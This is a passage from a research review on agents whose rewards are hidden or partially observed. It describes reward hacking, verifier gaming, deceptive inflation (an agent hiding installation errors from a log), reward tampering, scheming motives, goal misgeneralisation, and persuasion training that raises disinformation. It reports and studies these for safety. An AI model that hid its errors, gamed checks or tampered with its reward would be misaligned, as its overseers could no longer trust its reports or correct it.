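A pessimistic agent also ignores what it knows about similar situations. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, simulated a robot that receives +1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for overwatering one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. A neural network learns from the visible rewards to predict the rest. When the robot could see its rewards by accepting a penalty of 0.2 per step, it soon learned to water the plants properly without taking the penalty. With simpler methods,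 it kept taking the penalty. It did so on every step when it counted unseen rewards as zero, and whenever it watered a plant when it learned only from visible rewards.

In another test, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room. It watered the plants in the right half about as well, although its observations didn't rule out that watering was harmful there. This worked because the plants in both halves were alike. When the researchers added cacti to the right half only, the robot lost a point each time it watered one, but couldn't see the loss. It watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, even though its input represented them differently.

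To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward predictors, repeatedly sampled ten of them, and improved the policy according to the most pessimistic of the ten. The robot then watered one unfamiliar kind of plant about 0.8 times per episode, down from 4.0, although the 4.0 figure varied widely between runs. It watered familiar plants in the hidden half slightly more. The caution comes from disagreement among the predictors, so the robot would also neglect an unfamiliar plant that needed water. A company that estimates silent users' satisfaction from the users who reply must also choose between extrapolating too far and assuming the worst.

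### Working out which replies mean success

Sometimes the feedback contains the reward, but the agent doesn't know how to read it. The agents in Xu and colleagues' theory of language feedback had a verifier to interpret the feedback. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that must interpret it themselves, for instance when a user signals annoyance with a personal gesture. The agent sees a context x, takes an action a and receives a feedback vector y, but doesn't see the reward r, which is 0 or 1. It learns a policy π together with a decoder ψ that turns the feedback into a number between 0 and 1.

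If the agent simply maximised the decoded reward, it could choose a decoder that calls everything a success. It instead maximises the improvement in decoded reward over random actions, which equals

(V(π) − V(random)) × Δψ

Here V is the true average reward, and Δψ is the decoder's average output after a success minus its average output after a failure. The equation assumes that, once the reward is fixed, the feedback doesn't depend on the context or the action.

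Two negative numbers also have a positive product, so the agent might pair the worst policy with an inverted decoder. Suppose it has to name handwritten digits, and random guesses are right 10% of the time. A perfect policy with a perfect decoder scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while a policy that is always wrong, with an inverted decoder, scores only −0.1 × −1 = 0.1. With only two possible answers, both pairs would score 0.5 and the agent couldn't tell success from failure. The method therefore requires that random actions usually fail.

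Xie and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. After each guess, the agent received a picture of a handwritten 1 if it was right and a 0 if it was wrong, without being told what either meant. It reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for an agent that saw the reward and 90.6% for a model trained on the correct labels.

Sorting the pictures into groups would have been enough in this test, but it isn't always enough. Suppose a correct guess brings a picture of a 7 and a wrong guess brings any of the other nine digits at random. Under random guessing, all ten digits appear equally often, so the agent can't tell from the pictures alone that a 7 marks a correct guess. It can find out by noticing that a better policy can make 7s more common.

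The independence assumption often fails because people react to what the agent did as well as to whether it worked. A complaint about a new login page will probably mention the login page. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) shows how this makes the original method fail. In a version of the paper's example, a person thinks of a digit and the agent guesses it. The feedback is the guessed digit if the guess is wrong and the next digit up if it is right, except that a correct guess of 9 gives 0. An agent that always guesses 1 gets the feedback "1" 90% of the time, compared with 10% under random guessing. If its decoder treats "1" as success, it scores 0.8, the difference between those rates. A perfect agent gets every digit equally often, as random guessing does, so it scores 0 with any decoder.

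The new method learns a separate decoder for each action. It needs only a weaker assumption, that the feedback doesn't depend on the context once the action and the reward are fixed. For each action, it splits the feedback into two groups in the way that best matches differences in the context. Either group could mean success, so the method also needs an assumption to tell them apart. For example, if random guesses are wrong more than half the time, the rarer group is the successes.

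On 271 classification datasets where the feedback contained both the action and the reward, the new method averaged 35.7% accuracy and the original averaged 15.7%. Always giving the same answer achieved 25.3%, and an agent that saw the reward achieved 58.0%. With more data, the new method came closer to the agent that saw the reward, averaging 50.1% compared with that agent's 58.4% on the 83 datasets with at least 70,000 examples.

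The researchers also simulated a brain-computer interface in which a person imagines 7, 8 or 9 and then sees the agent's guess. The simulated brain signal mixed the sight of the guess with the person's judgment of whether it matched. The new method identified 89% of the numbers with 1% noise and 64% with 10% noise, while the original method stayed at chance, about 33%.

An agent that cannot see its reward can learn only under some assumption about how the feedback relates to the reward. If the feedback only repeated the context and the action, it would be consistent with every possible reward, and no algorithm could learn from it.

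### What an agent can value without seeing it

In the essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Vanessa Kosoy asks which unseen things an agent could sensibly pursue. Her example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates money to prevent malaria in Africa. Alice doesn't see the result, but someone could measure it, so the reward is imperceptible to her but still observable. An unobservable reward is one that no experiment could reveal, such as the well-being of a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence has no detectable effect on the world.

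Kosoy defines a state by the probabilities of everything the agent might observe from then on, for every way it might act. If two states agree on all these probabilities, they count as the same state and must have the same reward. If no experiment can distinguish a state from a coin flip between two others, its reward must be the average of theirs. States that behave almost identically for a very long time must also have almost the same reward.

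Kosoy proves that for any such reward, some experiment gives an estimate that is correct on average. Conversely, any experiment that is certain to end, together with a bounded rule for scoring its result, defines a reward of this kind. In this framework, an agent can value anything it could in principle test. This includes whether a silent user has left, because the company could phone the user. The agent can't test whether treasure lies to the left, so Kosoy's definition excludes the cases for which Kazemipour and colleagues recommend pessimism.

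The estimate applies to the state at the start of the experiment, because testing something can destroy it. Kosoy imagines an agent using levers to make paperclips inside a shuttered box. Opening the shutter reveals the paperclips but makes the machinery move chaotically and ruin them. The agent therefore has to open the shutter occasionally to learn, but keep it closed most of the time.

An agent can also see everything around it and still not know its reward. A robot sorting gold and silver balls by weight can tell them apart by sight, but it must run an experiment to learn which metal is heavier. Kosoy proves an upper bound on the regret of an agent that can see the state and alternates between acting and experimenting, provided that none of its mistakes are irreversible.

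That condition excludes cases where the agent is destroyed. A bodyguard robot might need to block a bullet with its body to save someone. If it observes nothing afterwards, all outcomes after its destruction count as the same state with the same reward, whether or not the person survives. Kosoy suggests that an outside advisor could supply the missing judgment, but leaves the details to future work.

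### Learning from consequences without a score

An agent can also learn what its actions do without estimating a reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues developed this approach in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) for language-model agents in environments such as websites, where a form may appear to go through with no sign of whether the agent filled it in correctly. Their method starts from recordings of an expert doing the task. At each step, the agent proposes a few actions that differ from the expert's, carries them out and records what happens.

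The researchers tried two ways of using these records. In implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict the state that follows each action, such as the error message after an invalid date, and then learns to imitate the expert. In self-reflection, the model compares the results of the expert's action and its own, and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. For instance, it might say that a $30 red shirt is the right colour but exceeds the customer's $20 budget, while the expert's $15 blue shirt doesn't. The model then trains on the explanation together with the expert's action.

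Both methods beat plain imitation on all eight benchmarks with all three models tested. The table gives some of the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Benchmark | Imitation only | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| WebShop (shopping) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
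| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

World modelling worked well where actions had predictable results, and self-reflection worked well where the agent had to plan around several constraints. What the agents learned also helped in unfamiliar situations. On ALFWorld tasks unlike those in training, the same model succeeded 63.3% of the time with imitation and 78.1% with world modelling.

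Seeing the consequences was essential. When the model wrote explanations of the expert's actions without seeing the results of any alternatives, its WebShop score fell to 25.0%, well below the score from imitation. When it was trained to prefer the expert's actions to its own, again without seeing the resulting states, it reached 53.1% at best before training collapsed.

But predicting consequences doesn't give an agent a reason to prefer one over another. A repair agent could perfectly predict that one command restores the customer database and another wipes it, without favouring either. In this study, the preference comes from the expert. After world modelling, the agent is trained to imitate the expert's actions, and self-reflection relies on the expert's action being better than the alternatives, which isn't always true. Self-reflection worked best with two to four alternatives at each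 step. When Zhang and colleagues generated many more, some of them also led to success, and the gains levelled off.

A reward can supply the ranking later. The researchers then trained the agents with GRPO on three benchmarks that score success automatically. After the same number of training steps, agents that had learned from consequences did better than those that had only imitated the expert. Models with neither kind of preparation did worst, and their training was unstable.

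## What do agents learn when the scorer sees only part of what they did?

The repair agent sees every command it runs, but whoever scores its work may see only a log, a summary or a few test results. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses how this partial view affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of attempts, and the training algorithm infers a return for each attempt from their choices.

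In their model, the evaluator sees observations o, such as the lines of a log, and has to guess what the agent did. The evaluator gives each possible attempt s′ a probability b(s′|o). If the same conduct always produces the same observations, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons infers

apparent return = Σ b(s′|o) · G(s′)

up to a constant, where G is the true return. The evaluator wants the right things and knows what each attempt would be worth, but the agent still learns to do whatever looks best from the evaluator's position.

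### An agent that can hide its errors

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The driver is worth 1 point. CUDA adds 10 points if it installs successfully and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also switch off error messages, which keeps a failure out of the log. Suppose the evaluator dislikes this enough to subtract another point for a hidden failure. If the log mentions only the driver, the agent may have stopped there or hidden a failed CUDA installation.

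Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and the evaluator thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean that the agent stopped or that it hid a failure. Stopping is worth 1 point and a hidden failure is worth −5, so the evaluator values the silent log at −2, the average of the two. A failure that the agent reports openly is worth −4, so hiding it looks 2 points better to the evaluator. The table compares this case with one in which the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

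| Plan | True return (50% success) | Apparent return (50% suspicion) | True return (10% success) | Apparent return (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, report errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the 50% case, the agent learns to hide errors, which Lang and colleagues call "deceptive inflation". A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to the evaluator than the truly best policy does, and if the evaluator overestimates its return by more on average.

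To a more suspicious evaluator, hiding errors no longer looks best, but neither does stopping after installing the driver, which is the right choice. The agent instead attempts another installation that will probably fail, because the log will then show that it hid nothing. This is called "overjustification", where the policy reduces the evaluator's average underestimate of the return but earns a lower true return than the best policy.

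Lang and colleagues prove that when observations contain no randomness, a policy that looks best without being best must show at least one of these two failures, compared with any truly best policy that doesn't look best.

Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, says in AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that the definition of deception assumes only trial and error. He compares deceptive inflation to a child who sweeps dirt under the furniture, and overjustification to a child who carries the broom through the living room so that his parents see him working. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objects that overjustification may be worth the loss in true return if it lets developers see what the agent is doing. In the installation example, that loss is 3.5 points, the difference between the true return of stopping (1.0) and the average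 true return of attempting the installation (−2.5).

### Recovering what the evaluator wanted

A designer who knows what the evaluator believes on seeing each log can sometimes work out the true return. In a second example, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a package that by default prints a message only if the installation fails. A log that mentions only Python could mean that the agent never tried to install NumPy or that it succeeded. Each of the other logs has only one explanation, so the designer can compare them to work out the value of installing Python alone. Suppose the evaluator sees the log that mentions only Python, is 90% sure that NumPy was installed, and values the log at 4.5 points more than Python alone. Installing NumPy successfully must then add 4.5/0.9 = 5 points.

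The same method fails in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent turned off error messages, so the evaluator's choices determine only an average value for the two cases. A return function that enormously rewards success with the messages off and penalises success with them on would fit the feedback perfectly, and an agent trained on it would hide its errors.

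In general, the designer can recover the return up to a constant only if every change to the state rewards that leaves the evaluator's expected returns the same, whatever the evaluator believes, also leaves the actual return of every possible attempt the same. When this condition holds, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered return. Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated evaluator in four settings where standard RLHF had failed. It found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent continued to hide errors.

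People don't hold a probability for every possible history of a computer, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of a few features:

true return = Σ λₖRₖ

apparent return = Σ εₖRₖ

Here λₖ is how strongly feature k is present in an attempt, εₖ is how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and Rₖ is how much the evaluator values the feature.

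In one of their examples, a reviewer misses a security vulnerability in a block of valid code. If the reviewer never notices a vulnerability in any block, the feedback contains no information about how much vulnerabilities matter, so a return function that rewards them fits the feedback as well as the true one. Adding one block in which the reviewer does notice a vulnerability solves the problem. Suppose the reviewer gives valid code 1 point and the block with the visible vulnerability −4. A vulnerability then lowers the score by 5 points, so the designer can correct the first block's score from 1 to −4, even though the reviewer still believes that block is safe.

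More generally, the designer can recover the return if the true features of every possible attempt are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the evaluator has believed in. But to correct the first block's score, the designer must know it contains a vulnerability. Lang and Forré suggest, but haven't tested, taking features from inside a large AI model, which may represent things the evaluator overlooks. This would work if a linear formula could translate the model's features into the evaluator's features and beliefs.

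### Why a gap is worse than noise

A test suite also evaluates only part of what a program does, because it runs the program only on the inputs that somebody chose. Suppose that on a hard task, 0.1% of the repair agent's attempts are correct and 1% are shortcuts that exploit a gap in the tests, and that both kinds pass. If each update multiplies the probability of every passing attempt by the same factor, shortcuts remain ten times as common as correct attempts. When nearly all attempts pass, about 91% are shortcuts and 9% are correct. Learning then nearly stops, because almost every attempt earns the same reward.

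Before training, this verifier passes all correct attempts and about 1% of wrong ones, so J, the difference between those rates, is 0.99. But the agent can learn to cause the verifier's errors, and by the end of training every wrong attempt passes and J is 0. If the errors were random, the agent couldn't learn to cause them, and training would favour correct attempts.

Ordinary gradient updates can make the ratio worse. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, consider a model that chooses among one correct answer, one shortcut and one answer that fails. If c and h are the probabilities of the correct answer and the shortcut, the logarithm of h/c grows at the rate

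(1 − c − h)(h − c)

so the more common of the two pulls ahead. Starting from 0.1% and 1%, shortcuts would outnumber correct answers by about 850 to one by the time 99% of attempts passed. Moya and colleagues caution that a neural network needn't follow this pattern, because an update to one answer also affects others.

The company can't discover the problem by studying its training records. If every answer that passed had been correct, the answers, rewards and updates would all have been the same, so a monitor that sees only these can't distinguish the two cases. Moya and colleagues prove this. They also prove that no adjustment based on those records alone can guarantee fewer shortcuts without losing correct answers, though a monitor that knows more about the task can do better.

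### Experiments with incomplete tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how much harm the gaps in a widely used test suite do. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, with GRPO on 250 short Python problems. To earn reward, a program had to pass the original tests, about three per problem, in one condition and a different set of about 105 per problem in the other. Each condition had five runs of 400 steps. The main comparison was preregistered, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed before data collection.

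The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. But on 292 other problems, which Zhang always scored with the larger test sets, the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference too small to indicate a trend. Longer runs with two other small models also showed no increase in this share, although for one of them the analysis could easily have missed a rise of four points.

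The wrong programs looked like honest attempts. The largest group from a single problem contained 55 programs, all different, and untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. So training kept rewarding the kinds of mistake the model already made but didn't teach it a new trick.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found that models can pass logic puzzles without finding the rule they were asked for. The model reads descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and has to write a rule that explains the difference, such as "trains with a red car go east". The verifier checks only whether the answer sorts the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains by name also passes. To detect these lists, they renamed the trains and checked each answer again, since a real rule still works after the renaming but a list of the old names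 fails. The table covers the 250 hardest puzzles.

| Model | Real rules | Lists that passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% |

More reasoning helped GPT-5 mini find both real rules and shortcuts. OLMo-3 used no shortcuts, but OLMo-3.1, which was trained with reinforcement learning for longer, did. No shortcuts appeared in any of the models that had not been trained on verifier rewards, as far as Helff and colleagues could tell about their training. But OpenAI hasn't published how it trained its models, and the models being compared differ in many other ways.

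Helff and colleagues got better evidence about the cause from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original verifier and one with a verifier that renamed the trains. With the original verifier, the reward kept rising after about step 250, but the reward for rules that still worked after renaming levelled off, and the gap between the two reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

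The two studies are consistent if the harm depends on whether the agent can find a reliable trick. Listing the trains works on every puzzle, whereas each gap in Zhang's tests let through particular mistakes on a particular problem. An experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review supports this explanation. A verifier that accepted any answer containing a certain word reduced a model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar gap worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. Zhang's models were small and trained only briefly, so a more capable agent might find a trick they missed.

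### What better scoring changed in the agent

Stronger tests prevented the shortcut in the train puzzles, but in Zhang's study they mainly made the training reward more accurate and barely improved the model. A company can estimate before training which problems need stronger tests. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count predicted well on which problems failing programs would later be rewarded (a rank correlation of 0.80), and 18 of the 250 problems accounted for about half of those rewards. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, which means feeding it large numbers of generated answers to find ones it wrongly accepts.

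Closing a scorer's known gaps can leave others open. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that retrained a language-model judge to reject meaningless phrases that had fooled it. The retraining prevented all eight training collapses seen with the original judge, but a new search found phrases that fooled the retrained judge 9% to 31% of the time.

Letting the scorer see more of the agent's work can have a larger effect. Moya and colleagues had Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, replace every digit in a sequence according to set rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong. They first trained the model on equal numbers of correct answers and copied hints. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, 99.4% of its answers passed, but only 2.2% were correct.

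The researchers then checked a random quarter of the passing answers in full. Their correction lowers the probability of the shortcuts that these audits find, and removes any part of the update that would change how fast the overall pass rate grows. The probability that shortcuts lose therefore goes to correct answers. With this correction, 95.2% of answers were correct, compared with 97.2% when they audited every passing answer. The result depends on accurate audits, and this shortcut was easy to recognise. Auditing fewer answers also makes the correction noisier. In a different experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, replacing the flawed verifier with an accurate one every tenth step didn't prevent a collapse, but doing so every second step did.

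The company could also measure results directly, as RLHS did by checking whether the customer's purchase met the requirement. In the CUDA example, a program could check whether the installation had succeeded, failed or never happened. With a 50% chance of success, reporting errors and hiding them would then each score 3.5. The agent would gain nothing by hiding errors, but it would also have no reason to report them, because the check doesn't read the log.

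Scorers can also be wrong about the behavior they do cover. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger test set and found that only 48% were actually wrong. Most of the others failed because of faulty tests, inputs the problem didn't allow, differences in convention or time limits. Lang and Forré describe a 2017 experiment in which people watched a video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The viewers sometimes rewarded the hand for being in front of the ball, because on screen it seemed to be holding the ball. Crash reports can mislead the repair company in a similar way, because a patch that breaks the reporting code also lowers the number of reported crashes.

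## Do agents come to pursue the outcome, the reward or something else?

Suppose the repair company solves its scoring problems. It counts crashes with a tool that the agent can't alter, and every patch that earns a high reward makes the software more reliable. After a year of training, the agent's patches are excellent, but the company still doesn't know what the agent will do in situations that training never included. The agent might work to prevent crashes, to keep the crash counter's reading low, or to get a high score from whatever program is scoring it. During training, all three goals lead to the same patches. If the counter later breaks and always reads zero, only an agent that works to prevent crashes has a reason to go on fixing bugs.

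A "goal" here means a pattern in behaviour. For example, an agent has the goal of preventing crashes if it competently prevents them in new situations, including those where it gets no reward for doing so.

### Rewards that come from the world

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect future agents to learn mostly from the results of their own actions. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates a proposed action without seeing its effects, because an agent trained this way can't discover strategies the expert doesn't appreciate. They want rewards grounded in an action's actual effects. A health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate, a language tutor from exam results, and a recipe assistant from whether people liked a cake made from its recipe.

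A single fixed measurement wouldn't let users direct an agent towards whatever they want, so Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that is itself a neural network. It takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the environment, and outputs one number. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine signals like this:

reward = w₁ · heart rate score + w₂ · hours of sleep + w₃ · steps taken

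The user then reports how satisfied they are, and a second learning process adjusts the weights to raise that satisfaction. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation, and argue that it could let a small amount of human feedback guide a large amount of independent learning. In a podcast, Silver applied the idea to the paperclip maximiser. He said that once the paperclips began to distress people, their distress signals would change the mix of rewards and the system would stop. He added that making this safe would still take an enormous amount of research.

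Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, agrees that such agents will be powerful but rejects the plan for controlling them. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he describes two ways the plan could fail.

One problem is specification gaming, also called reward hacking. An agent rewarded for the user's steps could strap the step counter to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for exam results could bribe the examiner. Adding user satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to pressure users into saying they are satisfied. Byrnes argues that adjustable weights don't solve this if every setting would lead a sufficiently capable agent to do something terrible.

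The other is goal misgeneralisation. Many agents judge a plan by a learned estimate of its value, since they can't know the actual reward until they carry out the plan. Training corrects the estimate afterwards, which is too late if the plan was to copy the agent to another computer or rewrite the reward function. Byrnes gives the example of someone who refuses an addictive drug. The brain's reward system would score the drug highly, but the person refuses it because of their learned values, before the reward system can respond.

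Byrnes's argument is an inference about agents that don't exist yet. He assumes that the agent can outmanoeuvre its users and that nearly all of its behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. He thinks today's language models are different because they get most of their tendencies from human writing. He accepts that developers can watch weaker agents for bad behaviour, switch them off and change the reward.

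He was too optimistic about how well that would work. In the discussion below the essay, he expected AI companies to fix the dishonesty of reasoning models such as o3 very soon, without needing new ideas. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. The revisions that Silver and Sutton propose must also be made in time, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for revising a proxy has the same condition.

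### Whether reward becomes the goal

Specification gaming would be especially dangerous in an agent that cared only about its reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning needn't produce such an agent. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

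The argument starts from the policy-gradient update, in which the reward only determines how strongly to reinforce the agent's actions. The agent doesn't need to know that the reward exists. Suppose a robot puts rubbish in a bin and its trainer presses a button to reward it. The update strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later work out what the button does, but no update has strengthened a tendency to act in order to get the button pressed. It may even have a reason not to press the button itself, since that would reinforce button-pressing and lead it to collect less rubbish.

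Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies the reward just as strongly as it selects for high reward. This is a reply to the common objection that training must favour agents that seek reward because it selects for high reward. If the target in a game is the only red object, for example, training also favours agents that seek red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for the spread of genes, yet people care about other things. Some algorithms have been proven to find the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the agent tries everything often enough, which no real agent does.

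Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world would usually earn more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. The two strategies earn the same amount only if the reward matches the task perfectly.

Suppose an agent can properly fix 80% of bugs, and 2% of the bugs have faulty tests that are easy to cheat. An agent that only tries to fix bugs passes 80% of the time. One that tries to pass the tests passes 80% of the sound ones and all of the faulty ones, or 80.4% overall. So training favours the agent that seeks reward, but only slightly, and only if it discovers how to cheat. Byrnes and Richard Ngo replied that an agent might therefore come to pursue the task itself before it learned to seek reward. Lukas Finnveden thought this less likely when the reward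 differs slightly from the task in nearly every case. For example, an agent trained on human ratings can almost always gain a little by considering what the rater will like.

Some learners clearly optimise reward. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, for example, search ahead for the moves with the best predicted result. Turner later limited the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the environment. Critics add that even a simple policy-gradient method can train a network that looks for reward. In a task with two levers, only one gives a reward, and the rewarded lever changes from time to time. A network without any input learns to pull one lever and keeps pulling it after the change. A network that receives its recent rewards as input can learn to switch after a few failures, and will continue to do so after training ends. Byrd and colleagues trained policies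 of this second kind, whose only inputs were past rewards and actions. These policies would presumably follow a misplaced reward as readily as a correct one.

Turner's argument therefore shows that reward needn't become an agent's goal, but leaves open the possibility that it will. When language models began to cheat on programming tests, many people thought this refuted the argument. Turner replied that writing the expected answers into a program is an unintended way of passing the tests, and is little evidence about whether the model values the reward itself. A model rewriting its own reward function would be better evidence. In Anthropic's earlier study of reward tampering, this happened in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

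But Turner also withdrew one of the original arguments, that an agent learns to value other things before it knows what reward is. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen any tendency they have to think about it. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, but still doesn't think ordinary training will produce it by itself.

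### Several goals, the same rewards

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares three predictions: that powerful AI systems will seek reward, that they will have a collection of habits suited to different contexts, and that they will have almost arbitrary long-term goals. The justification for all three is that a system with any of these motives could behave in ways that training rewards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) distinguishes systems that want training to preserve their influence, or want something closely tied to that, such as reward, from "schemers", which want that influence for what they can do with it later. A third possibility is a "kludge", a patchwork of other motives that together produce highly rewarded behaviour.

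These arguments describe what could happen but don't establish how likely each motive is. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the model leaves out how a system's motives might change when it reflects on them. But the basic point is easy to demonstrate in small experiments. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on video games with randomly generated levels, then tested them on slightly altered versions. The agents kept their skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal. More varied training levels reduced the problem.

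An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal needs a different remedy from one that has become incompetent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans with a biased estimate of reward, a better model of the world can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more effectively towards the wrong goal.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how many training levels must distinguish between two goals before the agent learns the right one. In their main example, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. A mouse that always runs to that corner does just as well as one that looks for the cheese, except on the few levels where the cheese is somewhere else.

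Let α be the share of training levels that tell the two goals apart, and let the return on each level lie between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on these, so

average loss in training ≤ α

If α is 1%, the agent's average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum can therefore produce this agent, which may then fail on every level where the cheese has moved.

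The alternative is to judge the agent by its worst case. An agent's regret on a level is how much less return it gets than the best policy for that level. Minimax regret trains the agent against an adversary that picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary picks levels where ignoring it loses the most return. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle have zero regret on every level. The optimum is therefore zero, and an agent within 0.01 of it loses at most 0.01 on average, whatever mixture of those levels it encounters later.

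Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of maze, with α from 0.001% to 10%. The last column of the table shows roughly how large α had to be for ordinary training, which uses randomly drawn levels, to teach the intended goal.

| Maze | Intended goal | Goal that also fits most training levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | 10% |
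| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

In the third maze, keys were scarce during training and chests plentiful, so collecting every key made sense. The test had ten keys and only three chests, and an agent that had learned to value keys wasted time collecting them.

The regret-based methods usually needed fewer of these levels. With the cheese in the corner, all succeeded when α was 1%, and some succeeded at lower values. The best method also edited levels to make new ones, and used the highest possible return on each level. Agents trained with it learned the intended goal in all three mazes even when α was 0.001%, or one level in 100,000.

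Outside a simple maze, nobody knows the highest possible return, so some experiments estimated it from the best attempt so far. In the keys-and-chests maze, agents seldom did well by luck on the levels that mattered, so the adversary underestimated the regret on those levels, and the editing method did worse than ordinary training. The adversary also couldn't choose a kind of level it had never seen, so when α was zero, the editing method worked only if its edits could create levels that distinguished the goals.

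The study also assumes that the reward is correct on the unusual levels. The equivalent for the repair agent would be training on cases where the crash counter fails but the reward still reflects real crashes. If the company computes the reward from the broken counter, adding these cases would reinforce the wrong goal.

### When an audience's choices supply the reward

Silver and Sutton list sales and likes among possible grounded signals. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what language models learn from such signals, using simulated customers, voters and social media users. Two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. Each setting had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

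For each item, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different biographies, who each read both messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. They saw only the messages, so they couldn't check them against the source.

El and Zou compared two kinds of training. In the first, the model learned to imitate the message that most people had chosen. In the second, it also learned to predict what each person had written about the two messages. The table shows each trained model's win rate against its untrained version, in percentage points above 50%.

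| Setting | Model | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Sales | Llama | +6.3 | +5.9 |
| Elections | Qwen | +2.4 | +3.0 |
| Elections | Llama | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| Social media | Qwen | +5.4 | +7.5 |
| Social media | Llama | +2.8 | +2.4 |

GPT-4o then judged whether each message contained one of several harms. The next table shows the percentage of messages it flagged.

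| Harm | Model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented product | Qwen | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Misrepresented product | Llama | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation, elections | Qwen | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Disinformation, elections | Llama | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
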